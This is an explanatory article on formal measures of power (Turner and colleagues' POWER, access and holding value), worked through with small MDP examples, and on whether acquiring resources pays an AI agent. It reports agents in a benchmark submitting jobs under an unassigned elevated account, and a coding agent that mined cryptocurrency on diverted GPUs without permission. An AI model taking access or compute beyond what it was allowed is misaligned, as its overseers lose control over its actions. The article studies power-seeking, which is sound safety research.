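# Formal measures of power as a test of whether acquiring resources pays in an environment

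## What it means to ask whether accumulation pays

Formal measures of power are ways of calculating, from a description of an environment, how much an agent could achieve in it. Researchers in AI safety use them to examine the old worry that capable agents will gather money, computing capacity and access whatever their goals are, because such things help with nearly everything. More modestly, an experimenter can use them to work out whether gathering a resource in a test environment would help an AI agent, and then judge the agent's behavior against the answer.

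Suppose an agent has to submit a training job to a shared pool of graphics processors (GPUs) before a deadline. Its account has a quota, and it can ask for more quota or a higher priority. Another account has higher limits. Nobody assigned that account to the agent, but it works when the agent tries it, and the agent submits the job under it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave language-model agents this task in a sandbox, a closed simulated environment with files and tools.

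The log of such a run holds one command, which fits very different situations. Perhaps the official route was stuck and the job would have missed its deadline without the extra capacity. Perhaps the agent's own account would have done just as well. Or perhaps the job would have finished either way, but sooner with more processors, and the agent correctly judged that the gain was worth having. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built versions of the task in which the official route is open, versions in which it is blocked, and versions in which the elevated account brings no advantage, and the same command could appear in the log of any of them.

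The amount of compute an agent uses doesn't settle much either. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that two models' demands on the machine varied 20-fold across 144 coding tasks and 1.8-fold between runs of the same task. An agent that uses nearly twice as much compute when it repeats a task may therefore be doing nothing unusual.

### States, rewards and the best an agent can do

The experimenter needs to compare what the agent could achieve with the extra compute and what it could achieve without it. The standard tool is the Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A reward function gives each state a number. Here it represents one possible goal, with higher numbers for states that are better for an agent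 with that goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the environment without a reward function, so that one environment can be examined under many goals.

A toy version of the GPU case needs three states. The agent starts in *small*, where it works on its own modest machine and can either carry on or request a larger one. A request moves it to *waiting*, where it can do nothing for one step before it moves to *large*. In *large*, it keeps the larger machine for good and can only carry on working. The goal is a long training run, with a reward of 1 for each step in *small*, 0 in *waiting* and 3 in *large*.

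A policy specifies an action for every state. Since the agent has a choice in only one state, there are just two policies, staying and acquiring. Both go on forever, so the plain sum of rewards is infinite for each and cannot rank them. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, solves this by setting how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The value of a policy in a given state is the sum of all the discounted rewards it brings from that state on.

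The easiest way to solve the example is to start at the far end:

- An agent in *large* collects 3 and is then in *large* again one step later. Its value V therefore satisfies V = 3 + 0.9V, which gives V = 30.
- An agent in *waiting* collects nothing now and moves to *large*, so its value is 0.9 × 30 = 27.
- An agent in *small* that sends the request collects 1 and moves to *waiting*: 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3.
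- An agent in *small* that stays there forever has V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10.

The optimal value, V\*, is the greatest discounted reward obtainable from a state under one reward function. In *small* it is 25.3, reached by acquiring. For this goal, environment and γ, acquiring yields 15.3 more discounted reward than not acquiring.

Within the same environment, whether the larger machine helps can depend on the goal. A short script might run equally well on both machines, while another job might not fit on the small one at all.

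| Goal | Reward in *small*, *waiting*, *large* | Value of staying | Value of acquiring | Gain from acquiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long training run | 1, 0, 3 | 10 | 25.3 | 15.3 |
| Short script | 1, 0, 1 | 10 | 9.1 | −0.9 |
| Job too big for the small machine | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

These are roughly the three readings of the GPU case. Someone who saw only that the agent sent the request could not tell which row applied.

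The discount factor can also change whether acquiring pays. In the long training run, acquiring gives up 1 on the next step for 2 extra on every step after that, so it pays when 3γ > 1. At γ = 0.25, staying is worth about 1.33 and acquiring 1.25, so an agent with the same goal does better by staying on the small machine. A low γ is also a rough model of a task that could end at any moment, which is one reason extra capacity may not be worth acquiring in a short test.

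### The instrumental convergence thesis

An action is instrumental to a goal when it helps to achieve that goal. The worry about agents that gather resources rests on the idea that some actions are instrumental to a great many goals. This idea is called the instrumental convergence thesis, and many later writers quote the version in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

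Two of the three goals in the table above favour the larger machine, which is a small example of convergence. Three hand-picked goals prove nothing, though. Turner and colleagues are more systematic, using a measure called POWER that averages the best achievable value over many goals.

Bostrom's formula refers to situations as well as goals, and a change in the situation alone can change whether accumulation pays. Suppose the agent has the same skill and still has the long training run as its goal, with γ at 0.9, but the queue now grants its request with some fixed probability at each step, and the agent waits until it does. At a probability of 1 in 10, sending the request is worth about 13.8, compared with 10 for staying. At 1 in 20 it is worth about 9.4. The break-even point is 1 in 18, so accumulation pays only when the probability is higher than that.

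Bostrom himself lists conditions of this sort. Agents without the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that investing in more is not worthwhile. The same can hold for an agent among rivals of similar strength, or for a latecomer who finds everything already taken. But he also argues that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without limit if it gave up nothing by doing so, because it could always use them to check the paperclips once more. In the three-state example, the short script loses 0.9 by acquiring only because the agent has to stop work for a step. If the agent could keep working while it waited, it would lose nothing by acquiring, and even a tiny use for the larger machine would make acquiring the better choice.

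Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds the same dependence using decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown and spreads a probability distribution over all the desires it could have. He has to stipulate the decisions it faces, because he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over every possible decision. He also proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. One of his examples is an agent whose only aim is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, which hoarding resources would only delay. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and finds at least some truth in it, but warns that it may predict little, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without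 knowing something substantive about its goals.

None of this refutes Bostrom, who claimed only that his thesis holds in a wide range of situations. But we can't assume that it holds in a particular sandbox without checking.

### Why the agent's conduct cannot supply the answer

The worth of a resource has to come from the environment and a stated goal, as the 15.3 and the −0.9 did above, without reference to what any actual agent chose. It would be circular to conclude that compute was useful to an agent because the agent took it. If whatever an agent takes counts as worth taking, no agent can ever gather too much or too little.

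This matters most when an agent acquires nothing. Suppose that the agent with the short script never requests the larger machine. That would not be evidence of restraint, because the request would have left it 0.9 worse off, and a competent agent with no scruples would not have made it either. The results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues show how easily this can arise in practice. In the versions of their seven tasks that left the official route open, agents completed 98.9% of the valid runs, and they succeeded through the official route in 95.7%. For an agent that only wanted to complete the task, the shortcut was therefore worth a few percentage points at most. Agents used it in 4 of 210 baseline runs, which is rather weak evidence of what they would do when more depended on it. When the experimenters blocked the official route, the count rose to 37 of 210. They caution that this version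 also depends on whether an agent can get past the block, so the rise is specific to how these tasks work.

Many experiments on power-seeking record only what a model does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, describes how experimenters often rely on proxies such as a model's refusal to shut itself down. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a language model reads another model's response and scores from 0 to 1 how clearly the response shows a behaviour such as acquiring resources that nobody requested. Such a score may measure the behaviour accurately without showing whether the resources would have helped.

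Assigning a single value to each kind of resource would not solve the problem either. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) let game-playing agents control how often they made decisions and added a penalty for compute to their ordinary reward. On the same training budget, these agents did better on 75% of the Atari games in a standard collection, and the behaviour they learned was on average three times as efficient. They also learned to use different amounts of compute in different games. This suggests that a unit of compute is worth a good deal in one game and very little in another, although the evidence comes from what the agents learned and is not an independent measure of that value.

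### Paying, permitted and done

Writers on power-seeking often conflate whether acquiring a resource benefits an agent, whether the agent is allowed to acquire it, and whether it does.

A resource can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his ends, but he is still not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. The three-state example has the same structure. An agent already in *large* is at least as well off as one in *small* under every goal in the table, but getting to *large* loses value for the short script. Whether accumulation pays therefore depends on what the agent gives up to get the resource as well as on the benefit of having it.

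An MDP does not represent permission unless someone writes it in. The calculation treats using the elevated account like any other available action, whether or not the rules allow it. An experimenter could express a prohibition as a penalty. In the long training run, a penalty of more than 17 for entering *waiting* would make staying the better policy. But this changes the goal, so the result shows only whether acquiring the resource is worthwhile for an agent that already cares about the rule to that degree. To find out whether an agent respects a rule, it is better to compute the resource's value for the bare task and record separately what the rules allow.

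In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. If all of those values went into one reward function, robbing the bank would not pay, and what pays would match what he does. The two can still differ in practice because an experimenter can write down the goal of the task but does not know what else the agent has learned to care about, or whether it pursues goals consistently.

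An agent can also acquire resources when doing so does not pay. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a coding agent in training diverted some of its GPUs to mining cryptocurrency without permission. No prompt had asked for this and the tasks did not require it. The paper calls such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but it does not calculate whether mining could have improved anything that the training rewarded, and the mining appears to have taken compute away from that training. It therefore remains unknown whether the mining paid, and for what goal.

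The benchmark with the GPU account is unusual in varying permission and usefulness separately. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed the shortcut but made it useless, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was both allowed and useful. But the designers only switched usefulness on or off, so the benchmark does not measure how much the shortcut was worth. Calculating what a resource is worth allows finer judgements. If an agent leaves a forbidden resource alone when it would gain 15.3 by taking it, that is some evidence of restraint. If it passes up the same gain when the rules allow it, it has probably planned badly. If an agent takes a resource that loses it 0.9, it has either made a mistake or is pursuing a goal other than the one in the calculation, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

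## POWER: the average of the best achievable value over many goals

In the GPU example, the larger machine helps the long training run and the oversized job but slightly hurts the short script. An experimenter who doesn't know which goal an agent has, or who wants a figure for the agent's position as a whole, has to combine these results. Turner and colleagues start from the dispositional view in philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and physical restraints reduce it because they make most goals harder to pursue. Their measure, POWER, gives each state of an MDP a number that is roughly the best an agent could do from the next step on, averaged over many goals.

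### Visits and rewards

An agent that follows a fixed policy passes through a sequence of states. These visits are discounted like rewards, with weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on. The policy's visit distribution lists the total weight of the visits to each state. If the environment involves chance, each total is an average over the paths the agent might take.

The three-state example had two policies. At γ = 0.9, starting in *small* and listing the states in the order *small*, *waiting*, *large*, their visit distributions are:

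- staying: (10, 0, 0), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10;
- acquiring: (1, 0.9, 8.1), because the agent spends one step in *small*, one in *waiting* and all the rest in *large*.

Both lists add up to 10. The total is always 1/(1−γ) because the agent is in some state on every step. Policies differ only in how they divide that total among the states.

A policy's value is the dot product of its visit distribution with the rewards, that is, the sum of each state's entry times that state's reward. In the long training run, the rewards are 1, 0 and 3, so staying is worth 10 and acquiring is worth 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 8.1 × 3 = 25.3, as before. If the uncertain queue grants the request with a probability of 1 in 10 on each step, the visit distribution for acquiring is about (1, 4.74, 4.26), so acquiring is worth about 13.8.

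The advantage of this method is that the visit distributions do not depend on the goal. The environment and the starting state fix a finite list of them, and a new goal is only a new set of rewards to multiply by. The optimal value for a goal is the largest dot product on the list:

V\*(s, γ) = the maximum, over all visit distributions **f** available from s, of **f** · **r**

Here **r** is the list of rewards. When a state offers more visit distributions, the maximum is taken over a larger set, which is how the mathematics represents having options. Some visit distributions never raise the maximum, though. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in either of two neighbouring states. Going back and forth between them earns a mixture of the two rewards, which is never better than settling in the better state. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and leaving it out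 never changes the optimal value.

### The average over goals

The next step is to choose a goal distribution, which assigns a probability to each reward function in a set, and average the state's optimal value over it. Turner and colleagues call the result the state's average optimal value.

POWER takes the best policy's value for each goal before averaging, and this order matters. Suppose the three goals in the GPU example are equally likely. Their optimal values in *small* are 25.3, 10 and 8.1, which average about 14.47. An agent that had to commit to one policy before learning its goal would do best to acquire, and would get about 14.17 on average. POWER uses the higher figure because it assumes that the agent knows its goal and pursues it perfectly, and that only the person measuring is uncertain about the goal.

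Thorstad reads the goal distribution as agents' own credences over possible reward functions. For Turner and colleagues, the uncertainty can instead belong to a designer who knows where a system will run but not exactly which reward function it will have, though they add that their results do not depend on such uncertainty. A tester could also treat the distribution as a list of tasks that matter, even when the agent's goal is known. Tarsney, who works with finite decision trees and values only final outcomes, arrives at a formal notion of power that closely parallels this one, so the basic idea is not limited to MDPs.

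### Two corrections

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward for the agent's current state, which no action can change. With the three equally likely goals, the average optimal value of *waiting* is 15 and that of *large* is about 16.67. An agent in either state will be in *large* from the next step onward, with nothing left to decide. The difference of 1.67 is only the average reward for starting in *large*. Subtracting the reward of the current state, R(s), removes this difference.

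The other fault is that the numbers grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Take a state that the agent can never leave, with an average reward of 1/2. Its average optimal value is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although the agent controls nothing in either case. The cause is the total weight of the visits, 1/(1−γ). After the current step's reward has gone, the remaining weight is γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ brings the total back to 1. With both corrections, the definition reads:

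POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Equivalently, POWER is the average reward per step that an optimal agent collects from the next step on, with earlier steps weighing more than later ones, averaged over the goals. In the GPU example with the three goals, it is about 1.53 in *small* and 1.67 in both *waiting* and *large*. Those two states leave the agent in the same position, and they now have the same POWER.

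The formula cannot be evaluated directly at γ = 0 or γ = 1, but Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly enough with γ to have a limit at both ends. As γ approaches 0, POWER depends only on the reward of the next state, and as γ approaches 1, it approaches the average reward per step in the long run. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the definition in the same form.

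### Three states worked through

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small environment in which nothing happens by chance. Three of its states are enough to show how POWER behaves. The names are added here for convenience:

- In *dead end*, the agent can only remain where it is.
- In *open*, the agent can remain or move to a neighbouring state, and it can remain there too.
- In *shuttle*, the agent can remain or move to a neighbouring state, but that neighbour sends it straight back on the following step.

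In the goal distribution, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent's current state has reward x and its neighbour has reward y.

At a dead end, the agent collects x on every step from the next one on, so its reward per step is x for any γ. The average of x is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.

In the **open** case, the agent goes to whichever state has the higher reward and stays there, so it collects the larger of x and y from the next step on. Both numbers lie below a value m with probability m × m, so their maximum has probability density 2m. Its average is the integral of 2m² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Again, the result does not depend on γ.

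**Shuttle.** If x is the larger, the agent remains and collects x forever. If y is the larger, its best plan is to go back and forth, collecting y, x, y, x and so on from the next step. The discounted sum of that sequence is (y + γx)/(1−γ²), and multiplying by 1−γ gives (y + γx)/(1+γ). Remaining fits the same pattern, because x is equal to (x + γx)/(1+γ). So for every goal the result is

(the larger of x and y, plus γx)/(1+γ)

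and, since the larger of the two averages 2/3 and x averages 1/2, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). At γ = 0.5 this is 0.9167/1.5, or about 0.611. At γ = 0.9 it is 1.1167/1.9, or about 0.588.

| State | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dead end* | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 |
| *Shuttle* | 0.611 | 0.588 | 5.79 |
| *Open* | 0.667 | 0.667 | 6.50 |

The order is the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, but the gap between *shuttle* and *open* depends on γ. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and *shuttle* offers the same choice as *open* for that step, so its POWER is near 2/3. As γ rises, the forced return counts for more, and *shuttle*'s POWER falls towards 7/12, or about 0.583, because the agent can visit the better state but can't stay there.

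### What the scale means

The 1/2 for *dead end* means no control at all, not half of full control. When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, any fixed policy earns 1/2 per step on average. An agent therefore gets that much in every state without choosing anything, and only the part of a state's POWER above 1/2 reflects choice.

Turner and colleagues also prove that a state's POWER cannot exceed the average, over the goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. No policy can do better than collect the highest reward on every step, and the normalisation makes the value of doing so equal to that reward. A state reaches this upper bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there.

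With independent uniform rewards and n states, POWER can be at most n/(n+1), the average of the largest of n random draws. For an environment of three states, this limit is 3/4. A state from which the agent can move to any of n others and stay there for good also has a POWER of n/(n+1). Going from one such option to two raises POWER by 0.167, while going from 10 to 100 raises it by only about 0.08. POWER is therefore not proportional to the number of options, and an agent that already has many gains little POWER from getting more.

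POWER also depends on the units of reward, and doubling every reward doubles it. The 1.67 for *large* in the GPU example and the 0.667 for *open* come from different goal distributions, so comparing them would be meaningless.

### A power-seeking action

POWER is a property of states, but the original worry was about what agents do, so Turner and colleagues also define when one action seeks more POWER than another. At a given state and discount factor, an action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. When an action's result is uncertain, this expectation is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

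Suppose an agent can either go to *shuttle* for certain or take a gamble that leads to *open* or *dead end* with equal probability. The gamble has an expected POWER of 7/12, or about 0.583. At γ = 0.9, *shuttle* has a POWER of 0.588, so the sure move is slightly more POWER-seeking. If the gamble led to *open* 60% of the time, its expected POWER would be 0.6, and it would be the more POWER-seeking choice.

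The definition only compares an action with a stated alternative, under a stated goal distribution and γ, and sets no threshold above which an action is power-seeking in itself. Because it uses "at least as high", two actions that lead to equal POWER each formally count as seeking more than the other. The definition also does not depend on what the agent wants or intends, so an agent that moved to *open* by accident would have taken a power-seeking action in this sense.

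Optimal agents do not always seek POWER, even though the measure is built from optimal values. Turner and colleagues give an example in a small environment with uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, where an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving to the first state is optimal for only a third of the goals, while moving to the second is optimal for two thirds. For most goals, the state with more POWER is a detour on the way to something the agent could have reached more directly.

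This can happen for two reasons. POWER measures an agent's position once it has reached a state and leaves out what the agent gives up to get there. It is also a mean, so large gains under a few goals can outweigh small losses under many. The short script in the GPU example illustrates the first reason. Requesting the larger machine leads to *waiting*, which has a higher POWER than *small* under the three goals, but the short script still loses 0.9 by making the request.

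### Different goals, different ranking

All the rankings so far depend on the choice of goals, and a different choice can reverse them. Turner and colleagues show this with degenerate distributions, which put all the probability on a single reward function. If that function gives a reward of 1 in *dead end* and 0 everywhere else, an agent in *dead end* collects 1 on every step, so the state has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. An agent in *open* or *shuttle* can never reach *dead end*, so both states have a POWER of 0.

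| The only rewarded state | POWER of *dead end* | POWER of *shuttle* | POWER of *open* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dead end* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Shuttle* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Open* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each state ranks highest once. An agent that wants only to be in *dead end* is best placed there, however few options that state offers. So a statement such as "*open* has more POWER than *dead end*" is incomplete without a specified distribution. Turner and colleagues recover a more general claim by asking which ranking holds for most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states.

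The choice of goal distribution can reverse which action seeks more POWER, even when the distribution isn't a single strange goal. Under the three goals of the GPU example, requesting the larger machine leads to a POWER of 1.67 and carrying on in *small* leads to 1.53, so the request seeks more POWER. Independent uniform rewards look more neutral than those three goals, but they give the opposite result. An agent in *waiting* or *large* has no decisions left to make, so both states have a POWER of 1/2. An agent in *small* can still choose between staying and acquiring, and at γ = 0.9 the POWER of *small* is about 0.66. By this calculation, the agent seeks more POWER by keeping its small machine.

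The result looks absurd, but in the three-state model *large* offers no options that *small* lacks. Its only advantage came from the goals' rewards, which were written by someone who knew that bigger machines finish long jobs faster. With uniform rewards, that advantage disappears, and *large* is just a state that the agent can never leave. For POWER to reflect what a resource is good for, an experimenter has to include that in the model, either as further states that the resource makes reachable or as goals that reward having it.

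### Power for an agent that is not perfect

The ranking can also depend on how capable the agent is. POWER uses the best policy that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Turner and colleagues point out that one policy open to anybody is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so everybody has the power to win the lottery by this measure, which is not how people normally use the word.

They therefore define a second version of the measure, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually come up with, given what it knows. Their example is an environment where the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand one. From the left-hand state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to one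 final state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third.

With uniform rewards and γ = 1, a perfect agent can choose among all five final states, so its POWER at the start is 5/6. An agent that has explored for a reasonable time will almost certainly have missed the two rare actions, so it can choose among three final states and its POWER is 3/4. An agent that knows nothing acts at random and gets 1/2. The agent's knowledge also affects which side has more POWER. For the perfect agent, the right-hand state has more, 3/4 against 2/3, because it leads to three final states and the left-hand state leads to two. For the agent that has missed the rare actions, the left-hand state has more, 2/3 against 1/2, because it offers two known outcomes and the right-hand state offers one.

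This matters when using POWER to judge a real system, because a test environment may contain a command that would make a resource very valuable but that no agent is likely to discover. Standard POWER would count that value in full, so an agent that ignored the resource would seem to be missing an advantage that it had no practical way of seeing. The second version avoids this problem, but someone has to specify which policy the agent would produce for each goal, and no simple formula supplies that for a language-model agent. It also makes the measure depend on the agent's abilities as well as the environment. This is not circular in the way that inferring a resource's worth from the agent's choices would be, because the goals and the environment still determine the value of each policy.

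## From the value of a state to the worth of a resource

POWER is defined for states, not for resources such as a key, a sum of money or a GPU quota. An experimenter can include such a resource in the model by adding what the agent holds to the description of each state. "In the hub with the key" and "in the hub without the key" then become two states, each with its own optimal value. The three-state GPU model already does this, since *small* and *large* differ only in the machine the agent has.

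Turner and colleagues similarly split a robot's state into its room number and its position within the room. The state has to include the resource because, in an MDP, it must include anything that changes what the agent can do next. The drawback is that each added resource multiplies the number of states. An environment with 50 positions and a balance of 0 to 99 credits has 5,000 states, and adding a single key that the agent may or may not hold doubles that to 10,000.

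### Access value and holding value

Once the resource is part of the state, there are two sensible ways to put a number on it.

For a given goal, access value is the optimal value at the start when the agent may acquire the resource, minus the optimal value at the start of an otherwise identical environment where it may not. This difference accounts for whatever the agent must give up to acquire the resource, because the optimal value with acquisition allowed already reflects that loss.

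In the version that allows acquisition, holding value is the optimal value when the agent starts with the resource, minus the optimal value when it starts from the same position without the resource but can acquire it.

In the GPU example at γ = 0.9, the two come out as follows.

| Goal | Request barred | Request allowed | Larger machine already held | Access value | Holding value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
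| Long training run | 10 | 25.3 | 30 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Short script | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Job too big for the small machine | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

The short script has an access value of 0, although sending the request would leave it 0.9 worse off. A perfect agent that is allowed to request the machine can choose not to, so permission never hurts it and access value is never negative.

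Holding value can be negative. Under independent uniform rewards, *large* had less POWER than *small* because an agent with the larger machine could never go back to the smaller one. A resource that the holder can always put down or ignore does not have this problem.

### A key and two locked rooms

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two values. An agent starts in a hub surrounded by four rooms, two open and two locked. The key to both locked rooms lies one step from the hub, and an agent that has picked it up can go straight from there to any of the four rooms. The agent can't stay in the hub or beside the key, and it stays permanently in the room it picks. The rewards for the four rooms and the key's location are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the figures below use the same normalisation as POWER.

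If the rules bar the key, the agent goes to the better of the two open rooms and gets 2/3, or 0.667, on average, as it did in *open*.

An agent that always fetches the key spends the next step beside it, where the reward averages 1/2, and then stays in the best of four rooms, where the reward averages 4/5. That one step has weight 0.1 and everything after it has weight 0.9, so the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.

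A perfect agent knows its goal and fetches the key only when that is better. Let a be the reward of the better open room, b the reward of the better locked room, and x the reward beside the key. For each goal, the agent gets the larger of a and 0.1x + 0.9 max(a, b). Integrating over all possible rewards gives about 0.788.

An agent in the hub that already has the key goes straight to the best of the four rooms and gets 0.8.

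| Situation at the hub | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Key barred | 0.667 |
| Key always fetched | 0.770 |
| Key fetched when the goal calls for it | 0.788 |
| Key already held | 0.800 |

The access value of the key is therefore about 0.121 and its holding value about 0.012. Their sum, 0.133, is the difference in value between having the key and having no way to get it. Multiplying by γ/(1−γ), which is 9 here, converts these figures back into discounted reward. On average over the goals, the agent would give up as much as 1.09 units of reward to keep the ability to fetch the key, but only 0.11 units to be given the key instead of having to fetch it.

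A small part of the access value does not come from opening locked doors. For one goal in ten, the best room is open but the place beside the key has a higher reward, so the agent goes there to collect it once. These goals contribute less than 0.002 to the 0.121.

Both numbers assume that the agent makes the best use of the key. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead defines the instrumental value of an action by comparing two policies that take different first actions and then follow the same continuation rule. If that rule is to pick the best room the agent can enter, fetching gains 0.77 − 0.667, or about 0.10. If the rule is to pick the better of the two open rooms, fetching yields 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.667 = 0.65 and loses about 0.017. A fixed continuation rule suits an agent whose habits the experimenter knows, but measuring the worth of the key itself requires letting the agent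 do something new once it has the key.

### Why holding the key adds so little

The optimal value of an agent without the key already includes the option of fetching it. An agent that starts with the key saves only one step, so holding value measures how much that step lowers the optimal value, not the value of what is behind the locked doors.

Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues limits such differences. If an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1−γ) times the reward range (the highest possible reward minus the lowest). With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The limit holds for every goal distribution within the range, however many other states the agent can reach from the two.

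The proof is short. Take the state with less POWER. From there, the agent can spend one step moving to the better state and then do whatever it would have done had it started there. At worst it collects the lowest possible reward, b, during that step. In the normalised sum, the next step has weight 1−γ and everything after it has weight γ, so

POWER(worse state) ≥ (1−γ) × b + γ × POWER(better state)

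The gap between the states is then at most (1−γ) × (POWER(better state) − b). POWER cannot exceed the highest possible reward, c, so the gap is at most (1−γ)(c − b).

This argument uses only the move from the worse state to the better one, so it applies to the key, which the agent can pick up and need not put back. Standing beside the key while holding it is as good as standing in the hub with it, since the same four rooms are one step away. The step beside the key brings an average reward of 1/2, so 1/2 can replace b, the lowest possible reward. This raises the floor to 0.77, which is exactly the value of always fetching the key. The holding value is therefore at most 0.03. It is 0.012, because a perfect agent skips the trip when its goal makes the trip pointless.

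As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches zero. A resource that a patient agent can get in one step therefore has almost no holding value, even if the agent could do nothing useful without it. Agents can have a strong reason to fetch the key even when having it raises the POWER of the hub by only 0.01. The difference is small because fetching the key takes little time, but the agent gets most of the access value only if it fetches the key.

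Holding value is the right measure for other questions, such as how much an agent loses when somebody takes its key. The agent loses 0.012 if another key lies where the first one did, and 0.133 if there was only one. Because the loss depends on whether the agent can replace the resource, an agent may have good reason to guard a large stock of something scarce but not a large stock of something common.

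### How far it pays to go

Suppose now that the key lies k steps away and that the agent has to decide whether to set out before it knows its goal. It will learn the goal in time to pick a room. On the way, it earns 1/2 per step on average, and those k steps have a combined weight of 1−γ^k. After that, it gets 4/5. Setting out beats settling for the two open rooms when

(1−γ^k) × 1/2 + γ^k × 4/5 > 2/3

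which simplifies to γ^k > 5/9. At γ = 0.9, this holds for up to 5 steps, since five steps give about 0.677 and six give 0.659. At γ = 0.99, it holds for up to 58. If one reads γ as the chance that the task continues for another step, the expected lengths are 10 and 100 steps, and the trip pays as long as it takes a bit less than six tenths of the expected length.

The condition applies to an agent that must use one rule for every goal. An agent that knows its goal can do better. With the key one step away, the best single rule yields 0.77, and choosing separately for each goal yields 0.788. Knowing the goal before the first move is therefore worth about 0.018.

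Economists use this difference, the average of the best choices minus the best choice on average, to analyze decisions that nobody can undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it for environmental planning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or wait and decide once the uncertainty about its benefits is gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing now brings 1 at once and 10 later, developing later brings only the 10, and the land left wild will turn out to be worth 0 or 16 with equal probability. A planner who replaces the uncertain worth with its average of 8 expects 11 from developing now and 10 from waiting, and so develops. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included,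 worked with averages like this. But a planner who waits and then chooses gets 16 half the time and 10 otherwise, which is 13 on average. This is 3 more than the 10 the first planner expected from waiting, and that difference is the quasi-option value of keeping the land undeveloped. It can never be negative, because the average of the larger of two quantities is never smaller than the larger of their averages.

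Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck defined for firms deciding when to invest, although Fisher argues that the two are the same. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the planner waits. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the best result with the option to wait and learn, minus the best result when the choice is now or never, which gives 13 − 11 = 2 in the land example. Access value has the Dixit–Pindyck form, with the option of fetching a resource in place of the option of waiting, so it already subtracts the best the agent could do without the resource.

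According to the OECD, quasi-option value matters when decisions are irreversible, outcomes are uncertain and there is a chance to learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If an agent can learn what it needs only by starting work, it is harder to justify gathering extra resources while waiting for information.

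### The average gain and the share of goals

As γ approaches 1, the delay from fetching the key becomes negligible, so the key helps only if the best of the four rooms is locked. By symmetry, this is true for exactly half of the goals. The average gain over all goals is 0.8 − 0.667 = 0.133, so the goals that need the key gain about 0.267 on average. The key therefore has a positive average value even though half of all agents with random goals have no use for it.

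The two statistics can rank the same choices in opposite orders. In an example of Turner's, somebody can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and leaves college open afterwards. If all ways of rewarding the three careers are equally likely, going straight to college is best for two thirds of them, because it leads to two of the three careers. But trade school has more POWER, because all three careers remain possible from there. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, its POWER is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for college.

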